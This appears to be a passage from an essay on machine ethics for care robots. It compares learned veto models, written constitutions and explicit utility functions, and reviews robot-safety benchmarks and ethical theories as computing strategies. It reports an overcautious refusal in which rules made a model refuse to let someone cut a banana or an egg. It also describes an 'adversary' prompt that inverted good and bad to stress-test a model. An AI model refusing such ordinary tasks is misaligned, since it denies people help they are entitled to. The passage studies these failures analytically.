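A neural network can replace the whole calculation. After training on many situations labelled with people's verdicts, it can score or veto a proposed action in one pass, which takes the same time whether the harm would come in a second or in a year. Many recent robots use *vision-language models*, large networks that take in images and text and produce text. These models have learned a good deal of common sense about harm, so a designer can prompt one to judge whether an action is acceptable.

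Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave such a model a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain English that it reads before each judgement (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). AI models wrote most of the rules. One model looked at an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera and suggested a change that could lead to danger, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator made the change. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones.

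Further steps were to merge overlapping rules, search for cases that would break each rule, and amend the rule to cover them. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing surgery, so the amended rule is to minimise harm. This is more sensible, but it brings back the calculation that the rule was supposed to replace.

The same paper introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgements of instructions with people's. Some scenes come from robot cameras and others from hospital injury reports. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro normally and in an "adversary" mode, where a prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

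| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good person", amended once | 929 | **88.8%** | 61.3% |
| 32 rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | **80.9%** |

In normal use, these constitutions add at most about five points, and a very short one does best. Detailed rules help mainly when something has corrupted the model's own moral judgements. The longest constitution is as long as a short novel, and reading it slows every answer.

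A demonstration over video showed how rules can go wrong. The model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. But a rule protecting fragile items also made it refuse to let someone cut a banana, and a rule protecting living things did the same for an egg. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana refusal as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

### Speed and accuracy in the later tests

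In September 2025 much the same group published ASIMOV-2.0, a harder benchmark that uses text, images and short generated videos. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that the best models of the time were much better at recognising a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it. Given a written scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. A moral utility function needs predictions of whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, and of how severe the injury would be afterwards. Top models reached only 74 per cent on the first and 66 per cent on the second.

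Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, about the time a person takes to walk a metre. It was within half a second in 56 per cent of the videos.

In another test, the models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. They broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Extra "thinking" before the answer reduced the violations, especially for small models. Robots need small models for their speed, but these were generally less accurate to begin with. So the learned judgement improves when the model deliberates at run time, which the designer wanted to avoid.

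Jindal and colleagues moved some of that deliberation back into training. They taught a robotics model to list the objects in a picture, mark each as allowed or not, and then answer. After training on 200 examples, it broke fewer limits than any of the major models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. This is compiling in Kuipers's sense, although the result is stored in the network's weights instead of in readable rules.

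The models have improved quickly since then. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that a language model called Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on four handling tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. It also reports how often six models refused four unsafe instructions, each given 20 times to each model. Testing one more model took three to eight hours, depending on how fast it responded. If waiting for answers explains the whole difference, the slowest model needed roughly two to four minutes longer per trial than the fastest. That delay may be acceptable when a robot is stacking bowls, but it is too long when the robot has to catch Ada.

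Making a robot more skilled doesn't by itself improve its judgement. *HazardArena* (2026) tests *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. It uses pairs of scenes that need the same movements but differ in whether the result is safe. For example, a robot might put a cloth down on a table in one scene and on a lit stove in the other. Training on safe examples alone made the robots more capable but didn't teach them when to hold back, a result the paper calls "hazard amplification". The paper tries two remedies, a separate model that checks actions at run time and training that includes examples of refusing.

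A care robot needs to do more than refuse instructions, because if Ada is already falling, there is no instruction to refuse. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that check only whether a robot accepts or refuses an instruction, and includes the robot's choice between dealing with a danger alone and handing over to a person.

### Judgements without an inspectable score

With an explicit utility function, an inspector can see that a fall scores −80 and work out that the robot would stay with Ada if the figure were below −118. A veto gives the inspector much less information. In the video demonstration, the model gave the knife and the hand a "violation score" of 92 per cent, but that score measures how confident the model was that the action broke a rule, not how much harm the action would do. A model might be 99 per cent sure that serving Ben slightly hot tea breaks a rule, and 40 per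 cent sure that lifting Ada would break her hip. A veto set at 50 per cent would block the tea and allow the lift. If the tea scores −2 and the broken hip −80, the expected harm is about 2 for the tea and 32 for the lift.

A veto also can't help when every option breaks some rule, because the robot then has to know which breach is worse.

An inspector can recover some of the missing numbers by experiment. She can describe Ada and Ben to the model repeatedly, raise Ada's chance of falling a little each time, and note the probability $p^*$ at which the model switches from going to staying. With the other figures from the first example, going is worth $10 + pF$, where $F$ is the score for a fall, and staying is worth −1.8, so

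$$F = -\frac{11.8}{p^*}$$

If a model switches at 15 per cent, its choices imply a utility of about −79 for a fall. If it switches at 5 per cent when she rewords the question, they imply a utility of −236 for the same fall, and no single utility function describes its behaviour.

Even with an explicit function, the inspector may approve of every number and still not foresee what the robot will do, because its choices also depend on a predictive model that is harder to check. But after an accident she can find out whether the robot wrongly predicted that Ada would stay in her chair, or predicted the fall and gave it too little weight. When a network has merged the prediction and the weighing, even its written explanation of what went wrong may be unreliable.

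Unfamiliar situations make this worse. If Ada starts a new drug that makes her unsteady only after meals, a network trained without such cases may classify her as safe without indicating any uncertainty. A robot with an explicit model could make the same mistake, but a nurse could correct it by changing one probability.

### Ethical theories as computing strategies

Rules, habits and calculations suit robots with different amounts of time, and Kanwal and colleagues apply the same idea to moral theories. They treat each theory as an efficient way to use a particular allotment of computation, divided between breadth (how many people the agent represents) and depth (how many steps it looks ahead). They call this account a caricature.

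| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | The largest total welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | The best plan that breaks no rule |
| Contractualism | Low | High | The best result for the worst-off person |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | A habit learned in advance |
| Care ethics | Only those nearby | Moderate | The best result for close relationships |

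In this scheme, a network that judges in one pass counts as a virtue ethicist, because it does its computing during training and does not look ahead when it acts. Two agents with the same values can still disagree if one considers more people and the other looks further ahead.

A deontologist could accept that rules shorten the search, because an agent can discard every plan that breaks one before comparing the rest. But Kanwal and colleagues judge all five theories by their regret on one fixed measure of welfare, $M^*$. Suppose $M^*$ counts lives. In the footbridge case, where pushing one man to his death would save five people, refusing to push him has a regret of 4, however fast the agent's computer is. A deontologist would consider the refusal correct, because she doesn't treat the rule as an approximation to a calculation she would rather have done.

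One difference between these attitudes is whether the rule should remain if computing power were unlimited. Hare's archangel would no longer need it, but someone who holds that "rights trump utility", a dictum Scheutz links to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, would keep it.

Kanwal and colleagues say that they favour no particular theory and that $M^*$ can stand for any fixed moral objective. But they build $M^*$ from the states people are in at each moment, so it can't distinguish a push from an accidental fall unless the state records who caused the fall. Even with such a record and a heavy penalty for pushing, an agent would push one man to stop someone else from pushing two others. The designer could penalise only the agent's own pushes, but then the agent would push one man today if that kept it from pushing two tomorrow. Many deontologists would reject both results.

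Contractualism doesn't fit either. Of the four plans for the night with Ada, Ben and Clara, D is best by the worst-off rule, with a total of 15, and A is best by the sum, with a total of 90. Measured by the sum, the contractualist's regret is 75 however much computing is available. The paper allows that people can disagree about welfare itself as well as about how to use their computing, and much of the disagreement between these theories seems to be about how to combine people's welfare.

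The difference matters when the hardware improves. The rule about consulting a supervisor exists because the robot might misjudge a dose, so the designers should relax it once the robot's record is good enough. A deontologist would keep a rule against killing a patient for his organs however well the robot can calculate. The two rules may look alike in a constitution, so whoever writes it should record the reason for each.
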